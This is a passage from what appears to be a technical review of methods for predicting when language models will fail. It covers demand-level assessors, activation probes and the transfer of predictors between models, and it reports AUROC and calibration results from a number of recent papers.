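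But this can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled Qwen 1.5B got plenty of questions wrong, about 10,400 of the 16,108. Llama 3B is similarly accurate, but its AUROC on withheld benchmarks is 0.778, compared with 0.705 for Qwen 1.5B. Among more accurate models, Llama 405B and Qwen 14B both answer about 70% of the questions correctly, but the AUROC is 0.818 for Llama 405B and 0.691 for Qwen 14B. Comparing models of equal accuracy also removes most of the distortion from wrong answer keys and some of the distortion from guessing.

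The alternative explanation is that reasoning models' failures follow a less regular pattern. Randomness might be one reason. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers usually run these models with a setting that makes their word choices partly random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A long chain of steps also leaves more room for errors that can't be predicted from the question, though the experiment does not test this.

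Another possibility is that reasoning models' failures follow a pattern, but a more complicated one. An assessor that Zhou and colleagues built without training a classifier gives some evidence for this. It starts from the model's ability on each scale, defined roughly as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. For ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$ on scale $i$, it computes

$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + g^r\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

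The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is above one half when the ability exceeds the demand and below one half when the demand exceeds the ability. The term $g$ measures how easy the answer is to guess, from 0 to 1. The exponent $r$ sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Small values of $r$ make the result depend more on the scales where the model's ability is below the demand, and 0.25 gave the best average AUROC of the three values tested.

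This formula works well for a model that fails when a question demands more than it can do. It scored 0.817 for Llama 405B but 0.733 for Qwen 14B, and 0.775 for Llama 3B but 0.697 for Qwen 1.5B, a gap of about 0.08 in each pair. With the trained random forest on familiar benchmarks, the gaps shrink to 0.04 and 0.03. The forest can fit combinations of demands that the formula ignores, so at least some of the failures that looked irregular followed a pattern. On withheld benchmarks the gaps widen again, to 0.13 and 0.07, which suggests that the extra patterns do not transfer well.

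Replacing the forest with a logistic regression, which can only add up the separate effects of the demands, supports the same conclusion. On withheld benchmarks, this lowered AUROC by just 0.01 for GPT-4o, but from 0.710 to 0.607 for o1 and from 0.691 to 0.612 for Qwen 14B. But giving the forest only the six most useful ratings raised o1's AUROC to 0.737, so o1 was hard to predict partly because the assessor had more inputs than it could use properly on new benchmarks.

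Zhou and colleagues argue that gaps in the training data are the likely cause, since the assessor's calibration error stayed low. This argument seems weak because even a constant forecast can be well calibrated. Low calibration error is consistent with both a shortage of varied questions and failures that the assessor can't tell apart. On withheld benchmarks, the calibration error was lower for o1 (0.015) than for GPT-4o (0.058), even though the ranking was much worse for o1.

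The shortage of hard questions probably explains much of o1's result but little of the smaller Qwen models' results. Distillation might explain some of the rest, since Zhou and colleagues classify o1-mini and all four Qwen models as distilled, and distilled models can combine good reasoning with limited knowledge. But o1 is not distilled and has a similar AUROC, so distillation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

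Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Harder questions.** Zhou and colleagues propose extending the demand scales from 5 to 10 and adding very difficult questions, such as less adversarial versions of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. If a shortage of hard questions is the main problem, o1's AUROC on withheld benchmarks should move close to GPT-4o's. If its failures are less regular, a gap should remain even when both models face a similar spread of easy and hard questions.
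- **The same model with and without reasoning.** Researchers could compare each distilled Qwen model with the original that DeepSeek started from, on sets of questions chosen to give both the same accuracy. This would hold most of the model's knowledge fixed. A further comparison with a model that can switch its reasoning off would also rule out distillation.
- **Repeated runs.** If a model gets the same question right on some runs and wrong on others, part of its unpredictability is random, and no assessor that sees only the question can remove it. If the results are stable but the AUROC is still low, the ratings must be missing something.

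### Forty-one models on one benchmark

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested more models on a much narrower set of questions. They took results for 38 open models from a public leaderboard and added three versions of GPT-4o, including GPT-4o mini. The open models came from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma and ranged from 410 million to 95 billion parameters. Each of the 41 models had 12 assessors, one for every combination of four text embeddings and three classifiers, for a total of 492 model-assessor pairs. The assessors trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and then made forecasts for other questions from it.

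Most pairs did little better or worse than guessing. The best had an AUROC near 0.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found that assessors' AUROC rose with model accuracy overall. Only accurate models had high AUROCs, but not all accurate models did. The results formed two clusters, and within the one with high accuracy and high AUROC, the more accurate models tended to have lower AUROCs, meaning they were harder to predict.

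Guessing alone could produce the difference between the clusters, and it may also help explain another result. For weak models, no assessor beat a constant forecast on Winkler's score, and the richest embeddings did worse than simple word counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the richer assessors overfitted and that these models are intrinsically hard to predict. That is probably right, but if the cause is guessing on multiple-choice tests, the conclusion may not apply to questions with written answers.

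The negative correlation among the stronger models is more interesting because guessing would push the correlation up. It resembles the fall in predictability from GPT-4o to o1 on familiar benchmarks, though *PredictaBoard* includes no model in the o1 or R1 line, so the cause may be different. The most accurate model got 75% of the questions right, so its assessor still had many failures to learn from. Wrong answer keys, a shortage of very hard questions, and failures that are inherently harder to predict could all contribute.

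The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because every model contributes 12 points to the plot and several models are closely related. Four are modified versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and three are successive versions of neural-chat. A fair test of the negative correlation would count each base model once and use the same assessor for all.

*PredictaBoard*'s scores are much lower than ADeLe's, most likely because the questions were different. The use of embeddings instead of demand levels is not the main reason, since even the simple word-embedding assessor scored 0.852 for GPT-4o on ADeLe's familiar benchmarks. *PredictaBoard* also included GPT-4o and used embeddings, some of them more advanced, but its best results were around 0.7.

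ADeLe mixes 20 benchmarks, so an assessor can do well on it by recognising which benchmark or task a question belongs to. It also mixes questions whose answers are easy to guess with questions whose answers are nearly impossible to guess. MMLU-Pro gives an assessor fewer such clues because its questions all come from one benchmark and share a general format. *PredictaBoard* also differs in the models it covers, many of which are small and score near the level of guessing. AUROCs within each of ADeLe's benchmarks would show how much of the difference comes from pooling. Until those are available, 0.88 is a better guide for someone who sends GPT-4o a broad mixture of requests, and 0.7 for someone whose questions are all of one kind.

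Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on. The assessors scored worse, especially on calibration, and the best combinations of model and assessor changed. The researchers left out GPT-4o because they had no results for it.

### When a stronger model is still easier to use

A user may care less about AUROC than about how many questions they can safely give the model. To measure this, Pacchiardi and colleagues find the lowest forecast at which a user can accept questions while keeping the share of errors below a fixed limit, then report the fraction of all questions the user can accept.

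Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an assessor never rejects a question that the model would get right. The assessor has to catch 63 of the 250 failures to bring errors down to 20% of the accepted questions, and 211 to bring them down to 5%. A model that is right 95% of the time meets the 5% limit without an assessor.

The best pairs at every limit therefore included models from the top quarter by accuracy. They could accept many questions with an error limit of 20%, but the accepted share dropped sharply at limits of 10% or lower. At limits stricter than 5%, it was close to zero for every pair, because the models were not accurate enough and the assessors were too weak to compensate. So a more capable model can be safer to use even if its AUROC is lower, but only when the user can tolerate a moderate number of errors.

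This measure depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the assessor, so it can't show whether failures have become easier to predict. It does show why that might matter less to some users than the model's average score.

### Earlier results and newer models

The earlier *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion about size. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues' summary, its assessor predicted performance effectively on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The assessor's predictions were better than those based on the subject models' own confidence, and its performance held up across model sizes. This fits ADeLe's results on familiar benchmarks, although an assessor can again gain from recognising the task when over 100 tasks are pooled.

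People seem to predict the results less well. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 forecasting challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than guessing. They also cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that human predictions become unreliable as models become more capable. A trained assessor may still be able to predict failures that surprise people, so these results do not contradict the rising AUROCs.

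There appear to be no published results for question-only assessors on models released in 2026. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the work on demand levels with ratings for four propensities, or behavioural tendencies, including giving opinions beyond what one knows. The paper compares random forests with and without these ratings and tests the differences in AUROC across 12 models. This comparison can show which inputs improve prediction, but it is not designed to show whether stronger models are harder to predict.

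Newer evidence covers models predicting their own success, which is a different problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The AUROC of these estimates improved with general capability only in the Claude family, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

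*Last Step Matters* (2026) includes more recent models and asks them to state their confidence partway through long tasks. Halfway through, AUROC was highest for Kimi K2.6 (0.671), which also had the highest success rate, and lowest for Qwen3.5-27B (0.583), the smallest of the five models. Among the other three, AUROC did not consistently rise with either size or success rate, so the paper draws no general conclusion about capability. Neither experiment trained a separate assessor on the questions, and a model can be bad at predicting its own failures even when an assessor could learn to predict them.

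Repeating the ADeLe experiment on a newer model would take fairly little work, since the questions already have ratings and the random forest trains in seconds. But if the model got 97% of the questions right, there would be only about 480 failures spread over 20 benchmarks, and some of those would be errors in the answer keys. A useful test of today's strongest models would first need many more questions that they usually get wrong.

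## Predictors that read the model's own internal signals

Probes usually predict a model's failures better than simple classifiers that use only the words of the question. This advantage seems to vary less with the model's size than with how its developer trained it. Probes often work worse on new kinds of question. It is still unclear whether a probe would beat a strong question-only assessor, such as one built on demand levels.

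### How a probe differs from stated confidence

A language model processes the whole question in one pass before it writes anything. At each layer, this pass produces a list of activations for every piece of the text, often two thousand numbers or more. A probe takes the list at the end of the question as its features. The training otherwise follows the usual steps for an assessor, commonly with a logistic regression as the classifier:

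$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the forecast depends on how far along that direction a question's activations lie. Nobody knows in advance which layer works best, so researchers fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation questions.

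A probe predicts only what its training labels describe. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in a chain of arithmetic and trained probes to detect it. The probes did so with an AUROC above 0.98 in five model variants of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the model's final answer wrong. A probe trained directly on the final results might have done better.

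The model's answer probability and the confidence it states when asked usually come after the answer, unlike a probe's forecast. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures for Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. Answer probability was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74), but stated confidence was better calibrated (ECE 0.13 against 0.20).

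When a model answers immediately with a single letter, its answer probability is closely related to a probe, because the model computes that probability from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. The two are much less similar when the model writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on several small Qwen models and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problem sets MATH and AMC, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

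In most of the mathematics tests, the model made five attempts at each problem and the researchers graded its most common answer. In programming, the model succeeded if any of five programs worked. These are the AUROCs:

| Subject model | Accuracy on MATH | MATH | GSM8K | AMC | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 0.844 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76% | 0.838 | 0.717 | – | – |
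| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83% | 0.845 | 0.784 | 0.848 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91% | 0.739 | 0.640 | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 87% | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91% | 0.842 | 0.660 | 0.735 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92% | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.69 |

Even GPT-OSS at high effort failed about 400 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, so the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.01. Six of the seven AUROCs on MATH are between 0.838 and 0.855, although accuracy ranges from 58% to 92% and the largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

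The exception is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the distilled model that was also the hardest to predict from demand levels on ADeLe's withheld benchmarks. It is as accurate on MATH as GPT-OSS at medium effort, but its AUROC is about 0.10 lower on the same questions. Reasoning alone can't be the cause of the lower AUROC, because GPT-OSS also reasons before answering.

The programming results show the opposite pattern, with the highest AUROCs for the weakest models. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B solved only 14% and 15% of the problems, and their probes reached 0.91 and 0.90. A model that solves only the easiest problems may be easy to predict because the probe only has to recognise those problems. The test also had no more than 341 problems, so each of these AUROCs is based on at most about 50 successes.

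Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the probes to pick one of the two 7B mathematics models or one of the three GPT-OSS effort settings for each problem. On MATH, this was as accurate as always using GPT-OSS at high effort and cost about 70% less.

### What happens as reasoning effort grows

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that probes get worse as GPT-OSS reasons for longer. The probes' average AUROC over three mathematics sets falls from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy on MATH rises from 86.6% to 92.0%.

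Much of the fall comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. At high effort, GPT-OSS got 28 of them right. Pairing each of the two failures with each success gives 56 pairs, and the probe ordered 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC was 0.375. That figure made up a third of the average, the same weight as MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Without AIME, the averages are 0.81, 0.75 and 0.77, and on MATH alone there is no fall.

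The same two failures also underlie the claim that a small neural network recovers part of the signal a linear probe misses at high effort. The network's average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the probe, but only because it ordered 48 of the 56 AIME pairs correctly. It did worse than the probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

AMC gives better evidence that AUROC falls at higher effort. It has 2,975 test questions, and GPT-OSS failed about 490 of them even at high effort. AUROC dropped from 0.793 to 0.691, far more than chance would explain. One of several possible causes is that the probe trained on only 640 AMC questions, which gave it few failures to learn from. If the model failed those questions at the same rate as the test questions, the probe had about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. On MATH, it had nearly 500 even at high effort.

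A classifier based on word counts also fell from 0.692 to 0.625 on the same AMC questions, so part of the drop is unrelated to activations. A shortage of questions that are hard for the model at high effort would lower both scores.

But long reasoning could also make success harder to predict from the activations before the reasoning starts, which is the interpretation Lugoloobi and colleagues prefer. Extra effort raised accuracy on AMC from 60% to 84%, a much bigger change than on MATH, so the results on AMC depended more on what happened during the reasoning. Training the probes on equal numbers of failures at each setting would help decide between these explanations.

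### The model's difficulty and human difficulty

Each problem in the AMC set has a difficulty rating estimated from the results of the secondary-school students who sat the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues could therefore train one probe to predict how hard a problem is for people and another to predict how often the model solves it. They scored both probes by rank correlation.

The probes for human difficulty reached 0.83 to 0.87 for every model and setting. The probes for the model's own success rate reached 0.64 for the two Qwen mathematics models, and for GPT-OSS they fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The activations therefore predict which questions students find hard better than they predict which ones the model itself will get wrong.

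Noise in the labels probably explains some of this gap. GPT-OSS made five attempts per problem, so its measured success rate could take only six values, and at high effort a large share of the problems must have tied at the highest value. Ratings based on many students are much less noisy. However, noise can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still more than 0.2 for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem.

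GPT-OSS wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it reliably solved them. The correlation between human difficulty ratings and the probe's predicted difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. Human judgments of difficulty may therefore become a worse guide to a model's mistakes as the model reasons for longer.

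### Whether larger models are more aware of their errors

The idea that larger models can better predict which questions they can answer goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. They tested a single series of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined answer probabilities and also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether the model could answer it. Most of the models had been pretrained but not trained to chat or follow instructions.

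Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested how well the probability a model assigns to its chosen letter predicts whether the answer is correct, using 14 chat models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. The average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo. It had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's accuracy and, among the 12 open models, 0.58 with model size.

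Twelve models are too few to estimate precisely how strongly AUROC is related to model size. The correlation is 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.87, and Plaut and colleagues call the relation weak. Within most families, the larger model had the higher AUROC. Llama 2 went from 0.573 at 7B to 0.694 at 70B, and Llama 3 from 0.712 at 8B to 0.817 at 70B. Yi barely changed between 6B and 34B (0.668 and 0.675), and Mixtral 8x7B scored slightly below the smaller Mistral 7B.

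Comparisons across families suggest that size matters mostly because it raises accuracy. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B both answered about 58% of the questions correctly and had similar AUROCs. However, models with similar accuracy can also have different AUROCs. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were each right about 67% of the time, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757. Guessing on multiple-choice questions also lowers the AUROC of weak models, so the correlation of 0.83 probably overstates how much self-knowledge improves with capability. Calibration error showed no clear relation with accuracy. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

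Later training can affect how well a probe performs more than model size does. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Probe AUROC was 0.769 for the base model, 0.838 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.846 for the mathematics version and 0.739 for the version distilled from R1. These scores differ by more than those of the 1.5B and 7B mathematics models.

### How well probes carry over to new questions

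Some probes work well on question sets they weren't trained on. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method than logistic regression. They found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on questions it got wrong from its average on questions it got right. In models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction learned from general trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. It did worse on arithmetic, where Lugoloobi and colleagues put its AUROC on GSM8K at about 0.6 to 0.7.

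Transfer between mathematics sets depended on which set the probe was trained on. For all the models in the table above except R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73 on GSM8K. For GPT-OSS at medium effort, it did better than the probe trained on GSM8K (0.725 against 0.629). Probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH lost 0.08 or less on the ordinary Qwen models, but on GPT-OSS they fell from about 0.85 to between 0.54 and 0.66. GPT-OSS finds GSM8K so easy that there are few failures to train on. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

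*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a sharper difference between models. Kazei trained probes for Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B on three sets of factual questions, then tested each probe on the other two sets without refitting it. He compared each probe's accuracy with that of always predicting the more common result. Llama's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 points on the others, keeping 81% of their margin. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than the baseline on the other datasets, with margins that were −54% and −14% of their original size, though Qwen's original margin was small.

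A probe can rank questions perfectly and still have a negative margin. Suppose it is trained on questions that the model gets right half the time, then tested on a dataset where the model is right only 10% of the time. If the probe still predicts success for half of the questions, its accuracy is at most 60%, compared with 90% for always predicting failure, so even a perfect ranking would give a margin of −30 points. AUROC on the new datasets would show whether Gemma's and Qwen's probes had lost their ability to discriminate.

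Refusals may explain part of the Llama result. Llama declined to answer 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, one of the three datasets, while Qwen declined 1.7%. Kazei counts refusals as failures, and they may be easier to predict from activations than mistakes are. When he removed refusals, the Llama probe's margin over the best classifier without access to activations fell only from 24.9 to 20.8 points on PopQA. But he ran this check only on probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, so refusals could still account for more of the margin when probes were tested on other datasets.

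Kazei suggests that Llama's training is the reason, because Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it tends to get confidently wrong, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That is plausible, but the transfer test included only one small model per family, so it can't distinguish a difference between families from a difference between individual models. Size is an unlikely explanation, because moving from the 1.7B to the 4B Qwen model raised the margin on PopQA only from 4.4 to 5.8 points, although that comparison did not involve transfer. Four versions of a single Qwen model differed by up to 0.11 in AUROC, so a result for one Llama model may not hold for another.

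Transfer may fail because models represent correctness differently for different tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for correctness in each of school science, biology and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. They used 50 examples per task and tested five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In three of the five models, every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value, and the highest in any model was 0.31.

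If two directions are perpendicular, moving along one doesn't change a question's position along the other, so a probe for science questions could miss the signal that matters on TruthfulQA. In the three smallest models, choosing answers with the science direction instead of the model's own probabilities raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction estimated from TruthfulQA raised it by about 40. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

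Angles alone can't explain every case. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for science and biology were nearly perpendicular, yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. Activations tend to vary together, so two probes with very different weights can still give similar forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also recorded the activations after adding a candidate answer to the question, so their directions check whether a given answer is right. The pattern may hold for probes that forecast before the answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

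### Whether internal access beats reading the question

On the same questions, probes predict failures better than simple assessors that use only the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes scored 0.06 to 0.08 higher in AUROC than word counts on MATH, for both GPT-OSS and the Qwen mathematics models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that their probes outperformed both baselines without internal access and the models' stated confidence.

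Kazei used a stricter baseline, the best of four classifiers for each task. The classifiers drew on the question's words, its length and other simple features, its subject and a label for its expected difficulty. On his own set of 784 questions, Qwen's activations improved accuracy over this baseline by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise. On TriviaQA, the gain was 9.6 points for Qwen and 21.3 for Llama. So the benefit of using activations varies a lot, even among models of similar size.

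None of these baselines is as strong as the best question-only assessors. In ADeLe, demand levels did slightly better than word embeddings on familiar benchmarks and far better on withheld ones. A similar improvement could remove much of the advantage that probes have over word counts, especially on unfamiliar questions. A strong outside assessor could also outperform a probe in some cases, because a probe can use only what the subject model has computed. A small model's computations may not capture what makes a question hard, while GPT-4o's rating of the same question might.

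*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It tested a probe on the activations of Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe was applied after Ouro had written 48 tokens (short pieces of text) but before it had stated an answer. It had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for word counts from the question and those first tokens. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text was a stronger baseline than the word counts, and the paper concludes that the activations do not beat every predictor that uses the visible text. The test had only 45 wrong answers.

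Internal signals can also add little once the model has answered. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model over a baseline built on the output. The gain was less than 0.005 on a task where the baseline was already near its ceiling.

The newest models with pre-answer probes are the four Qwen 3.5 models, from 2B to 27B, in *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that runs entirely on local hardware. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models so that their activations would predict success more clearly. The system skips any model that the pre-answer probe predicts will fail, and a second probe checks the finished answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system reached 81.8% accuracy, while two methods that must generate an answer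 before they can reject a model reached about 70% in the same time. On MedMCQA, another medical set, the advantage was only half a point. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the pre-answer probe from the effects of the fine-tuning and the second probe, so they show that the whole system can be useful but not how predictable the newer models' failures are.

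## Whether a predictor built for one model works for another

An assessor trained on other models' results can rank questions for a new model almost as well as one trained on the new model's own results, if the questions are of a familiar kind. It is much less certain whether its probabilities are right. The main test of this with assessors given only the question covers no model newer than January 2024. Tests on newer models mostly give the assessor the finished answer too, which provides much more information.

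If different models fail on the same questions, an assessor built for one model can help predict another's failures. This can avoid most of the work of building an assessor from scratch, which requires grading thousands of the new model's answers.

### How much models' failures overlap

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one from the same family on some questions, which limits how well a predictor built for one works for the other. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared several sizes of BERT, an early Google language model, on three text-classification tasks. After allowing for random differences between training runs, they found that BERT-Large did worse than the far smaller BERT-Mini on at least 1% to 4% of the questions, although its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher.

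Counting how often two models get the same result overstates the overlap, because accurate models agree a lot by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both succeed on 81% of the questions and both fail on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A measure called error consistency, originally designed for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

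$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the results match, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected to match by chance. In the example, $k$ is 0. If the results matched on 91% of the questions, $k$ would be 0.5.

If two models are equally accurate, using model A's recorded successes and failures to predict model B's gives an AUROC of $(1+k)/2$, or 0.75 when $k$ is 0.5.

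A good assessor can do better than that, because part of the mismatch is luck. Suppose models A and B each have a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 10% chance for each hard one, on the earlier test with 100 questions of each kind. Their results match on 82% of the questions, so $k$ is 0.64 and A's results predict B's with an AUROC of 0.82. An assessor that only distinguishes easy from hard has an AUROC of 0.90 for both models. An assessor can therefore transfer very well between two models even if their results in single runs overlap only modestly.

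Models' errors seem to overlap more as capability grows. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency to count two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and to account for the probabilities a model gives each option. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Guessing probably explains some of this, since two weak models' random guesses coincide no more often than chance.

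*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard whose questions had up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

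On the larger leaderboard, with accuracy held constant, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. It was also about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than origin, adding about 14 points, while a shared developer added only 2.

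But two models that choose the same wrong option whenever both fail a question could still fail mostly different questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise more direct evidence from a 2024 paper by Siska and others, which found that models' successes were correlated on four benchmarks. On one of the four, questions with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of success across models. An embedding-based assessor needs both the correlation between models and this link to embeddings, because it can only transfer the shared difficulty that its features pick up.

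Wrong answer keys inflate all of these figures. When a key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake. Suppose wrong keys account for a third of the questions that two accurate models both fail, and on the rest the models choose among three wrong options at random. They would give the same answer on 56% of the questions they both fail, despite having no real tendency to make the same mistakes. An assessor that learned to recognise questions with wrong keys would also seem to transfer very well, because every good model is marked wrong on them.

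### How the ranking can survive when the probabilities do not

Suppose an assessor exactly predicts model A's chance of success on each of three equally common kinds of question. Someone then applies it to a stronger model B, whose odds of success are four times A's on every question.

| Kind of question | Forecast, and A's success rate | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.80 |
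| Easy | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The three kinds have the same order of difficulty for both models, so no other ranking would suit B better. The AUROC is 0.77 for A and 0.76 for B. But every forecast is too low for B, so the expected calibration error rises from zero for A to about 0.25 for B.

A user who accepts answers only when the forecast exceeds 0.75 would now reject B's answers to medium questions, although 80% of them are right. This wastes some of B's ability but does little other harm. Using a strong model's assessor on a weak model is more dangerous. An assessor built for B would forecast 0.80 on medium questions, so the same user would accept A's answers to them, half of which are wrong.

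In this example, multiplying the odds of every forecast by four makes them all correct for B. A small sample is enough to estimate the multiplier roughly, since 100 graded answers give B's overall success rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This recalibration fails if B has improved unevenly. If B were much better at mathematics but no better at trivia, the forecasts would rank some questions in the wrong order, and recalibration can't change the order.

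### Using an assessor unchanged

The simplest kind of transfer is to train an assessor on one model and use it unchanged on another. For question-only assessors, the closest published test seems to be a baseline in *100 instances is all you need*. Pacchiardi and colleagues pooled the results of many older models, ignoring which model produced each result, and trained a single assessor on the questions' embeddings. Such an assessor can only learn how hard a question is for models in general.

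The researchers tested the predictor on two collections of results. HELM-Lite covered 30 models on 4,285 questions from six sets, including ones on law, medicine and mathematics. They trained the predictor on results from 18 of the models and tested it on four versions of Claude and four Llama models. KindsOfReasoning covered 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 questions from 22 datasets. There they trained on results from versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and tested on four versions of GPT-4.

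On familiar kinds of question, a method that also used a few of the new model's own results generally did at least as well as the pooled assessor, and often better. Those results helped less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of question. In four of the seven tests on withheld tasks, the pooled assessor or another simple baseline beat the method that used them, though AUROC was quite low for every method in most of those four.

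The pooled forecasts for GPT-4 must have been too low wherever they reflected the success rates of much weaker models. The experiment measured only AUROC, so it could not show this.

One model's confidence can also be used to predict whether another model will answer correctly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Shrivastava and others in which confidence scores from Llama models sometimes predicted GPT models' correctness better than the GPT models' stated confidence did. The 2023 paper involved no training on past results, so it shows that the same questions can be hard for two models, but not that a predictor trained on one model works for another.

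### One assessor for many models

An assessor can also train on many models at once and take the subject model's identity as an input. This follows the original definition of an assessor, which included the system's profile. The early forest for GPT-3 and BIG-G worked this way.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on eight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would get a question right, and used the probability of "yes" as the forecast. They trained it on about 10,000 graded answers to MMLU questions from each of the eight models. They tested it on about 3,500 other questions, the same ones for every model, so that it never trained on one model's answer to a question used to test it on another.

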